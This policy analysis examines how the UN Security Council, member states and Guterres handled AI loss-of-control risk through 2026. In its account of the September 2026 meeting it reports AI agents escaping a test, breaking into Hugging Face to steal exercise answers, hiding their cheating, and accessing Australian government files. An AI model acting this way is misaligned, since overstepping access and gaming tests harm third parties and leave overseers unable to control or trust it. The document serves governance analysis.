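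Russia was much more consistent. At the first meeting its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said states were already discussing autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and that duplicating that work would be counterproductive. He also questioned whether AI was within the Council's remit and wanted experts to discuss it for several years, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). In 2024 Russia pointed members to the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where governments had not even agreed on basic terms. In 2025 it said AI-assisted cyberattacks belonged in the UN's new forum on cyber security.

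The duplication argument works well for weapons and cyberattacks, because each has a forum in which more states can take part than in the Council. It works less well for loss of control of civilian systems, which none of those forums was set up to handle. Russia had a partial answer by 2025, when it welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither could give a state orders in an emergency.

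Russia also complained that Western states are overrepresented on the Council and could use it to protect their technological lead. Many developing countries share the worry that a few states will make the rules. That worry is a less convincing reason for Russia to fear the Council, since Russia can veto any resolution.

In 2025 Russia's representative said that racing to build AI without comparable efforts on safety could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Russia and the United States, both permanent members, resisted a Council role, but Russia wanted to deal with the risk elsewhere, while the United States dismissed the concern.

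China became more supportive of a Council role in AI. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, mostly defended the UN as a whole against rules made by small groups of countries, and criticised barriers that keep technology from developing states. The following year China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance and non-traditional security risks "indispensable". The tasks he proposed were narrower. He wanted the Council to explore AI in peacekeeping and to promote a joint response to misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. When he said that AI must remain under human control, he turned at once to autonomous weapons. China did not rule out a role for the Council in dealing with loss of control, but it did not ask for one.

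Britain and France were the most willing to keep AI before the Council, though neither had a plan for what the Council should do about AI systems that escape human control. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told members in 2025 that superintelligent systems would soon be able to coordinate and act on people's behalf. He proposed learning to use such tools safely and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as part of that effort. France wanted the Council to add to the work of other bodies within its existing mandate, which France described as conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. A year later, France used its presidency of the Council to put the safety of advanced AI on the programme.

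## What happened when the Council took up loss of control in 2026?

On 23 September 2026 a leading AI scientist and the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council on the dangers of advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. Governments disagreed about how to respond and reached no agreement at the meeting. In November the Council held another debate on new technology, mostly about war. Latvia and Greece set up an informal group of experts, which was the main new arrangement that autumn.

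### The incidents behind the September meeting

France called the September meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. He explained why France had called it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused particularly serious accidents that summer, even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure.

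The best-known incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days in its own timeline. Barrot wrote that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them. If so, they were trying to cheat on a test rather than do damage, which would mean that an agent can attack somebody without having a hostile goal.

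OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside organisations' systems during similar tests.

Another case became public on the day of the meeting. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The site held statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

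The Australian case did much less visible harm than the July attack on Hugging Face, but it is easier to describe as the Council's business because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's systems. In the July attack, one company's agents attacked another company. The public did not hear about the Australian case for about three months. Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident, and the delay supports his view.

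Many governments were already talking about AI that week. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with only five statements in the debate four years earlier.

### Why France thought the Council should deal with it

France gave two reasons, which concern different risks. One was that AI makes it easier to acquire dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation presents this as France's basis for bringing AI within the Council's remit. This argument is fairly safe because the Council has dealt with the spread of weapons of mass destruction for decades, but it concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

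Barrot gave the other reason in his article, arguing that the summer's incidents showed that AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, which makes them a real threat, and that France considered the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei agreed, telling members that misuse and loss of control were serious enough to concern the Council and not only ministries of economy or telecommunications.

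This second argument does cover loss of control, but it doesn't establish that an escape would threaten peace between countries. The incidents show only that agents can escape and break into other people's systems. An escape could threaten peace if a government found an unknown agent in its military or power networks. The government might well blame a hostile state and retaliate before anyone traced the agent to a company's failed test. The agents in the known cases caused nothing like this, so France was asking the Council to act on a foreseeable danger that had not yet occurred.

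At the meeting, Barrot compared AI today to the beginning of the atomic age and said that countries had to regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. That history is less encouraging for the Council than he made it sound. In 1946 the General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy that reported to the Security Council, but the commission failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a system of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites today, was founded only in 1957, under its own treaty.

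### What the four speakers asked for

Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke alongside Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Their main requests overlapped a good deal:

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; licences for frontier AI; agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
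| Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are; fast incident reporting; secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support; evaluation and verification systems that keep up with AI; common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control |
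| Delangue, Hugging Face | More transparency; stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; support for open-source models |

Three of the four wanted better incident reporting. Near misses are the best evidence anyone has about loss of control, and companies currently decide for themselves what counts as one. Governments can agree to share incident reports even if they disagree about whether AI could ever wipe out humanity.

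Bengio criticized the companies most strongly. He said their agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, as Stanciuc reported, and that these actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people think the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. That is a good answer about the incidents, but his claim that the dangers are "real and imminent" goes beyond them. The incidents show that agents already disobey instructions, but not that a catastrophe is near.

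He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Altman unintentionally supported him by telling the Council that OpenAI had already slowed development on its own because of safety concerns. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, but said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

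A company can slow down by itself, as OpenAI did, but if it does so for long, a less careful rival may take the lead.

Bengio's point therefore applies best to the leading companies acting together, and they would need a way to check on each other. Under the licensing he calls for, a government could instead refuse to let a company go ahead.

Amodei argued that there was little time. He said that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. He thought the same trend would produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre in a year or two, or perhaps less. His company sells the technology, and his forecast assumes that the trend continues.

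His three proposals differ in how much they would add. The first was for a narrow agreement, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Nearly every country has already banned those weapons, however they are made, under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty has no inspectors, so a new ban would change little unless it came with a way to detect violations. The second proposal, for evaluation and verification, would take the most work, because a state would have to let others check its best models without revealing how they work. Only the third, on testing standards, explicitly addressed loss of control.

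Altman said companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can align them (make them act as people intend), monitor them and keep them safe, Xinhua reported. The value of that rule depends on who judges the evidence. If the company does, the rule would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was secure. Altman also warned against concentration of power and said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

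Delangue, whose company was the target of the July attack, was the least alarmed. "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. He criticised "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" in discussions of AI, and said "fear-based narratives" were a bad basis for decisions. He thought the biggest risk was asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

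He has a point about language, since a government can't learn which safeguard failed from a story about an evil machine. But Bengio's case rested on what the agents did, and milder words would not change that. Delangue's account of the defence is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can evidently hinder defenders too. However, attackers can also use less restricted models, and Hugging Face's success doesn't show that a hospital or a small government could defend itself as well.

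All three executives would gain from some of the rules they proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models for dangerous behaviour, so common testing standards would probably cost them less than they would cost a newcomer. Rules that apply to everyone would also protect a careful company from losing customers to a reckless one. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it benefits when governments favour open-source AI. Bengio has no model to sell, but he asked governments to promote AI that is safe by design, which LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is trying to develop.

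These interests justify checking the proposals but not rejecting them. Altman, for example, asked for incident reporting even though it would embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic more than most companies.

### How governments replied

Britain supported France's view that governments had to act. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology leaders were right to tell governments that preventing disasters could not be left to the companies alone. Britain's message was more urgent than in 2025, when David Lammy talked about learning to use powerful systems safely.

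The United States took the opposite view. Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or constrain it "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He accepted international dialogue, as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also described domestic measures. The government had worked with leading developers to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses.

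Kratsios appealed to democracy, saying that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Altman had also appealed to democracy, but he concluded that governments needed to cooperate internationally. The Australian case shows why cooperation is needed, because Australians depend on American rules to keep an American company's agents out of their government's systems but can't vote in American elections. Kratsios's argument would also be stronger if Washington were keen to regulate, but President Trump has said that the United States doesn't need new rules specifically for AI.

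Kratsios called AI "superintelligence" throughout, because Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, which Yi Zeng had warned the Council about in 2023. If the American usage spreads, a UN text on "superintelligence" could refer to such a system or to an ordinary chatbot.

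China wanted more international cooperation but was also concerned about who controls the technology. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also argued that splitting into rival technological camps would endanger everyone, because countries' standards would not match and their systems would not work together.

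That is plausible for loss of control, since two camps with different tests and different definitions of an incident would find it harder to warn each other. But Fu also called for open-source ecosystems, and an open model is harder to shut down than one that runs only on a company's own computers, because the company can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

Despite this quarrel, the United States and China agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents the same week. Russia could also block a Council decision, and in 2025 it had preferred to leave AI to other UN bodies.

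RMF24 reported that the September meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development. A month later, Barrot still called it the first step in an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but could not be reversed.

### The return to war in November

The next countries to preside over the Council also chose technology as a theme, but not the safety of frontier AI. Greece held an open debate on new technologies and security at sea on 29 October (Pavļuta-Deslandes, 2026, *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*). Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate called "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change" on 24 November.

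Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, had already lowered expectations, even though Latvia was one of the elected members most interested in AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, she told reporters that AI would stay on the Council's agenda, but that the Council did not intend to write global rules for it, because that was the General Assembly's job. Under that position, the Council could still raise an alarm or respond to an emergency, but it would not set the standards that Altman and Amodei had asked for.

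The theme left little room to consider a civilian company losing control of its own system in peacetime. Latvia wanted members to discuss how technology is changing armed conflict and how it could help with early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and postwar recovery, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). The planned speakers fitted that purpose. WAM reported in Arabic that they were Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, along with a researcher from the International Peace Institute and a Microsoft executive.

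Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The week before, a push by about 100 countries to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had failed in Geneva. India, which spoke as a state outside the Council, wanted to keep the issue of such weapons in the Geneva talks. Its ambassador said the risks of AI were real, but he was referring to misuse by terrorists and other armed groups and to manipulated data, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

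Rinkēvičs came closest to the September discussion. He spoke about autonomous weapons that attack too fast for people to assess the situation, and about Latvia's growing anti-drone industry. But he also asked for AI models to be tested before public release, for independent evaluation and for information about incidents to be shared, according to Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026). He added that nobody wanted *The Terminator* to come true, the kind of image Delangue had complained about.

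His three requests were sensible, but tests before public release would not have prevented the July attack, which began during a company's own test.

The November debate was again mostly about AI on the battlefield, though the chairman's speech included a few ideas from September. Reports of the debate mention no resolution or presidential statement on AI.

The informal expert group may matter more than either meeting. The group, which deals with technology, peace and security, first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. It somewhat resembles the working group that Zeng proposed in 2023, and it could give members a regular place to hear about incidents such as the one in Australia. But an informal group can't bind anyone or make a company hand over evidence, and its subject is broad enough that drones could take up much of its time. It also depends on its sponsors, Greece and Latvia,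 whose Council terms end in December 2026 and December 2027.

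## What has Guterres said and done about AI as an existential threat?

António Guterres has himself called the unchecked development of AI an existential threat since at least January 2024. Before that, he mostly passed on warnings from AI developers. But in the Security Council he has talked mainly about weapons and disinformation. His most successful AI initiative is the Scientific Panel, which he got through the General Assembly. His ten years in office end on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Council still had not agreed on a successor.

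### From other people's warnings to his own

Guterres first spoke to the General Assembly about AI in 2017, when he warned of disruption rather than extinction. He praised AI's "spectacular" potential but said it could dramatically affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline by UNRIC, the UN's information centre in Brussels.

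Guterres first used the phrase "existential threat" about AI on 12 June 2023, when he told reporters that scientists and experts had declared it an existential threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He said the world had to take them seriously, but he did not say that they were right. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Guterres had called the press conference to present a policy brief on hate and lies online, and he added that the new AI systems must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing.

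He was similarly careful at the Council's first AI meeting the following month. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, and he again cited its creators as the people who warned of existential risks. But he also said that governments which failed to address AI's risks would be "derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations", as the United Nations reported. One can believe that without thinking a catastrophe is likely. Among the dangers he listed himself, malfunctioning AI systems came closest to loss of control, but the two are a little different, because a system that escapes its developers' control may work extremely well at something they didn't want.

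In January 2024 Guterres made the claim himself instead of attributing it to others, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that climate chaos and the runaway development of AI without guardrails posed serious, even existential, threats. That September he told the General Assembly that new technologies posed "another unpredictable existential risk", in addition to the climate crisis. He went on to describe conflict, inequality, manipulation and the power of a handful of companies, but did not explain how AI could threaten humanity's existence.

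His Council speeches in this period were more conventional. In December 2024 he asked the Council to act decisively on international guardrails and warned that delay would increase the risks to peace, according to The Manila Times' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). In September 2025 he told members that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". His accompanying demands were mostly about war, although the line sounds like a warning about superintelligence. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* lists his four priorities as human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, trustworthy information and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Global rules could cover systems that escape their developers, but Guterres did not single out such systems.

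### What he meant by "runaway" AI

Guterres spoke about AI much more often in 2026. In January he warned against letting a handful of companies control the algorithms that shape people's lives (UN News). In July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He told the meeting that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that companies were deploying it faster than anyone could keep up, including the people building it (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He described this as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent".

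Later that month, Guterres (2026) used milder language in *Secretary-General*, his speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity this century and "could also become one of its greatest risks". He also thanked China for bringing governments together and praised President Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance.

Guterres's best-known statement on AI named runaway AI, climate change and inequality as "three existential threats". He made it at a press conference on 16 September, six days before world leaders met in New York, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, took "runaway" to mean loss of control in its headline, *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity*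 (2026).

That reading is probably too narrow. In Davos and Geneva, Guterres had used "runaway" to describe companies developing AI faster than he thinks anyone can govern it. At the September press conference he again talked about competition, warning of a "race to the bottom" that could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, an Associated Press report. A race can cause loss of control, since a company in a hurry may skimp on testing, but it can also lead to misuse or war. Guterres was therefore warning about a cause of several possible disasters, and he didn't say which one he feared most.

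This vagueness is politically useful, because a government can worry about a reckless race without believing that machines will ever escape human control. But it also gives the Security Council little to act on, since escapes and misuse call for different measures.

Guterres still relied heavily on the industry for evidence. He said that nobody could ignore the concerns of those "on the frontlines" of AI, days after Amodei had proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. By then he also had a source that doesn't sell AI, the Scientific Panel. According to Business Standard, the panel's preliminary report in July warned of harm to users' mental health, use of AI as a destructive tool, social and environmental damage, and "challenges associated with controlling the technology". The last warning supports his concern about control, but it is much weaker than "existential threat".

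### The Cold War comparison

Guterres repeated the three threats on 22 September in his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He also compared AI to nuclear weapons, in a passage that the Belarusian state news agency BelTA gives in Russian. He said the danger lies less in the technology than in a lack of accountability, oversight and openness, and that the developers themselves were sounding the alarm. He recalled that at a turning point in the Cold War, rival powers realised they had to manage their shared existential risks, and set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and stop crises from escalating. He wanted governments to treat AI with the same urgency because of their rivalry rather than in spite of it.

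The comparison does show that governments don't need to be friends to warn each other about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still set up a direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But they agreed on it between themselves, without a Council decision, so the history supports the bilateral channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on that week better than it supports a role for the Council.

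Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons and generally knew where they were. A government can therefore warn a rival about an escaped AI agent only if its own companies have told it about the escape.

On 24 November Guterres spoke to the Council again, at Latvia's debate on technology and conflict. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) and Yeni Şafak report that he described three risks from AI: its use in war, the spread of falsehoods, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by profit and geopolitical rivalry. This time the harms he attributed to the race were disputes over energy, water and minerals, and developing countries' lack of influence. He did not mention a system escaping its developer among the three risks, though the Council had devoted a meeting to that subject two months earlier.

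His proposals that day were more relevant to loss of control. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted direct lines of communication between countries to prevent miscalculation, and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", but he did not say who would provide that oversight. If governments carried all this out, it would cover most of the functions of an institutional home.

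### What became of his proposals

Guterres has had more success with proposals to study and discuss AI than with proposals to restrict it:

| Proposal or initiative | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new UN agency for AI (June and July 2023) | Governments have not created one |
| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (July 2023) | A push to open negotiations failed in November 2026 |
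| The High-Level Advisory Body on AI (October 2023) | It delivered its final report in September 2024 |
| A scientific panel and a global forum on AI | The General Assembly created both in 2025; both met in 2026 |
| A world summit on AI (September 2026) | No date |
| Common baselines for frontier AI with independent oversight (November 2026) | No agreed text |

The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons was part of *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres's main policy document on reforming the UN's work on peace and security, published two days after the Council's first AI meeting. In it, he also asked states to write national AI strategies, negotiate norms for military uses and strengthen oversight of the technology in counter-terrorism. None of these recommendations specifically addressed a civilian company losing control of its AI. The document therefore left out at least one important form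 of a risk that he would later rank among the three greatest.

The most ambitious idea Guterres supported was an international AI agency. In June 2023 he said he would favour one inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that only member states could create it. A month later he told the Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity, and mentioned three possible models: the atomic agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that national authorities apply to airlines; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. By naming all three, he left open whether the new body would police AI or only study it.

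Guterres appointed the High-Level Advisory Body and asked it to work out the options. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, but no agency for the time being. They thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to ask whether that has happened. In November, Guterres asked for a framework with independent oversight, which would be a step towards such an institution, but he did not call for an agency.

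World leaders accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. After the Assembly created the panel, Guterres recommended its members for the Assembly to appoint. On 1 July 2026 he presented the panel's preliminary report with its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He called the panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

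The panel was a real achievement, and its first report came about three years after Guterres first spoke about existential risk. Governments could accept the panel relatively easily because they only had to learn about AI, whereas the autonomous-weapons treaty would have taken weapons away from armies that want them.

The summit is the least developed of his proposals. When a reporter asked in September why he didn't use the gathering of world leaders for a summit on AI, he said there was no time to prepare one properly. According to Business Standard, he thought a serious summit would make "full sense at the right moment" and had to include governments, companies, scientists and civil society. If he meant that every major government must attend, the United States could prevent the summit by staying away. He had little more than three months left in office, so he was in effect leaving the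 idea to his successor.

### Why his statements bind no one

The UN Charter gives the Secretary-General no power to make rules for states, so governments and companies can ignore his warnings on AI without breaking any law. A warning to the press or the General Assembly also does not formally bring a matter to the Security Council. He could do that under Article 99, but he has not used it for AI.

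Guterres's influence comes from his ability to speak to every government at once, appoint advisers and put ideas into reports that states then discuss. His formal independence from governments also makes him more credible as a neutral source. He used these advantages well with the Scientific Panel, but they work only when enough governments already want roughly what he proposes, or at least don't mind it.

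The American government wants countries to regulate their own AI companies instead of relying on global oversight. In the week of the September press conference, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", Business Standard reported.

Guterres replied to part of this. He agreed that "national action is essential", but called global coordination "indispensable". When reporters raised geopolitical divisions, he said that the countries most advanced in AI should establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. Contact and information exchange are modest requests, and the United States accepts international dialogue. The independent oversight he called for in November is much harder to reconcile with the American position, and he has not explained how he would persuade a government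 that refuses it.

Guterres argues that rivalry makes cooperation more necessary. This is convincing for warnings about accidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power network, both governments would benefit from a quick explanation. The argument is less convincing for limits on development, which would also require rivals to accept verification.

CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) summed up Guterres's decade in office as an attempt to make the UN a mediator in conflicts and a forum for governing new technologies, while major powers increasingly bypassed it. This is a little harsh about AI, since the General Assembly created the two bodies he wanted, but it is fair about the Security Council, whose permanent members never agreed on a common response to the threat he described.

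### Who comes next

The next Secretary-General's term begins on 1 January 2027, but nobody had won the job by 4 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Council had held ten informal ballots, equalling the record from 1996, and there were eight candidates at the last count. In the tenth ballot, on 30 November, every candidate drew opposition from at least one permanent member, The National's *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026) reported.

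Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, had the most support, with eleven members in favour and four against, including two permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her. A diplomat told The National that it was probably Britain.

Neither frontrunner is best known for work on loss of control. Grynspan's agency published a report in 2025 that dealt mainly with the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, and she called for more international cooperation so that developing countries could benefit. Nusseibeh was her country's UN ambassador when it co-hosted the informal Council meeting of December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Rafael Grossi of Argentina has the most relevant inspection experience because he runs the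 International Atomic Energy Agency, but eight Council members opposed him, including three permanent members.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Washington wanted a Secretary-General who could resolve international conflicts, and complained that the UN's budget had tripled in 25 years without a matching increase in peace. He did not mention AI as a criterion. Candidates still have a reason not to campaign for global oversight of AI, because the United States can veto them.

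If the deadlock lasts into January, the UN may need a caretaker secretary-general. Guterres has said he will not stay on, according to Prokerala's *UN may need contingency plan if Security Council deadlock*. ABC News reported that some diplomats think one of his deputies in the Secretariat could run the organisation while the Council keeps looking for a successor. A caretaker could continue the Scientific Panel's work, but would have little standing to press Washington and Beijing for an AI summit.

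## Does calling AI an existential threat change what the UN does?

Calling AI an existential threat has probably helped bring ministers and company heads to the Security Council, but the UN has taken no exceptional measure because of it. The main results so far, a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, came through ordinary General Assembly resolutions. Political scientists' theory of how such claims succeed or fail helps explain what is missing at the UN.

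### How a problem becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In securitization, someone presents an issue as an existential threat, an audience accepts the claim, and this justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

The theory treats a warning as an action, much as saying "I do" at a wedding changes two people's legal status. Whether the danger is real is a separate matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks. Governments accept the accidents as normal but have fought wars and suspended civil rights over terrorism.

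A political issue that has not been securitized gets public debate, laws and a budget under the usual rules. Securitization lets leaders go around those rules. Declaring an issue an existential threat is only a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the relevant audience agrees that the threat exists and that it calls for exceptional measures.

| Element of the theory | Meaning | In UN discussions of AI |
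|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Whoever declares the threat | Guterres, Türk, Bengio, some governments and company heads |
| Referent object | The thing in danger, which has an accepted claim to survive | Usually humanity, sometimes states or the peace between them |
| Existential threat | The danger to its survival | A reckless race, escaped systems, misuse or AI weapons, depending on the speaker |
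| Audience | Those whose agreement makes the measures legitimate | Council members for a binding order, all member states for an Assembly resolution |
| Exceptional measures | Steps outside the normal rules | None so far |

Many prominent people at the UN call AI an existential threat, but they don't agree on what the threat is. The UN's summary of the Security Council's September 2025 debate used the term for the misuse or weaponization of AI, especially by armed forces. A government could fully accept that claim and still see no reason to worry about a company losing control of its own AI system.

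### Why humanity is hard to defend

In most securitizations, a government says that its own country is in danger. Macrosecuritization, a term from *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009), refers to cases where the danger is global and the thing to protect is humanity. Buzan and Wæver noted that states easily portray each other as threats but have difficulty persuading an audience with claims about the whole international system. One likely reason is that humanity, unlike a country, has no rival to define itself against.

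Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change had succeeded. Their standard for success is demanding, since governments have signed major treaties on both issues. Those treaties suggest that a failed macrosecuritization can still leave useful rules behind.

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states keep failing to protect humanity from threats of its own making. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI from 2014 onwards. In the abstract, reprinted in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he concludes that whether states succeed depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete.

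According to Sears, leaders choose between two accounts of a danger. In one, humanity is at risk and rivals have to restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is at risk and the rival is the danger. Three things influence which account wins:

1. how stable the balance of power is;
2. how powerful the domestic groups that make security claims are, and what they want;
3. what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

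Two of these conditions look bad for AI in 2026. The United States and China are competing for the lead, and President Trump has called the danger to humanity a hoax. The domestic groups are harder to judge, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for international safety rules while their companies compete to build the technology.

Sears's theory fits the Council's record on AI well, though he died before its first meeting on the subject. But three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Rivals can also agree on a small measure because each wants to protect itself, as the United States and China did in September 2026 when they set up a channel for AI incidents.

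In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), Lewis-Jones argues that protecting humanity ultimately depends on states coming to see it as part of their own national security. On that view, Guterres would do better to tell Washington that an escaped AI agent could shut down American hospitals than that humanity is in danger.

### Threat language and risk language

The most detailed recent study of AI securitization covers the United States rather than the UN. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 texts and statements from government bodies, technical experts and the press. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code appeared and then read the passages in context.

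They found two ways of presenting AI as a security matter. Threat language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language looks at the conditions that could lead to harm and asks for prevention, safety margins and regulation. The contrast is clear in two official documents:

| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission on AI, interim report (2019) | President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) |
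|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job influences the language it uses, so a defence body will tend to find enemies. If that holds for the UN too, a Council that spends most of its time on wars will tend to treat AI as a question of weapons and hostile states, as it mostly has in its meetings.

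Most of the technical experts in the study presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI used threat language, according to the study. Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, both warned about humanity's survival and asked for ordinary regulation.

Guterres also speaks of existential threats but asks for common baselines and shared methods of evaluation, which governments could adopt without declaring an emergency. This may be sensible diplomacy, but the proposals don't clearly follow from the threat he describes. Sceptical governments may find his warning alarmist, while those already frightened may think he is asking for too little.

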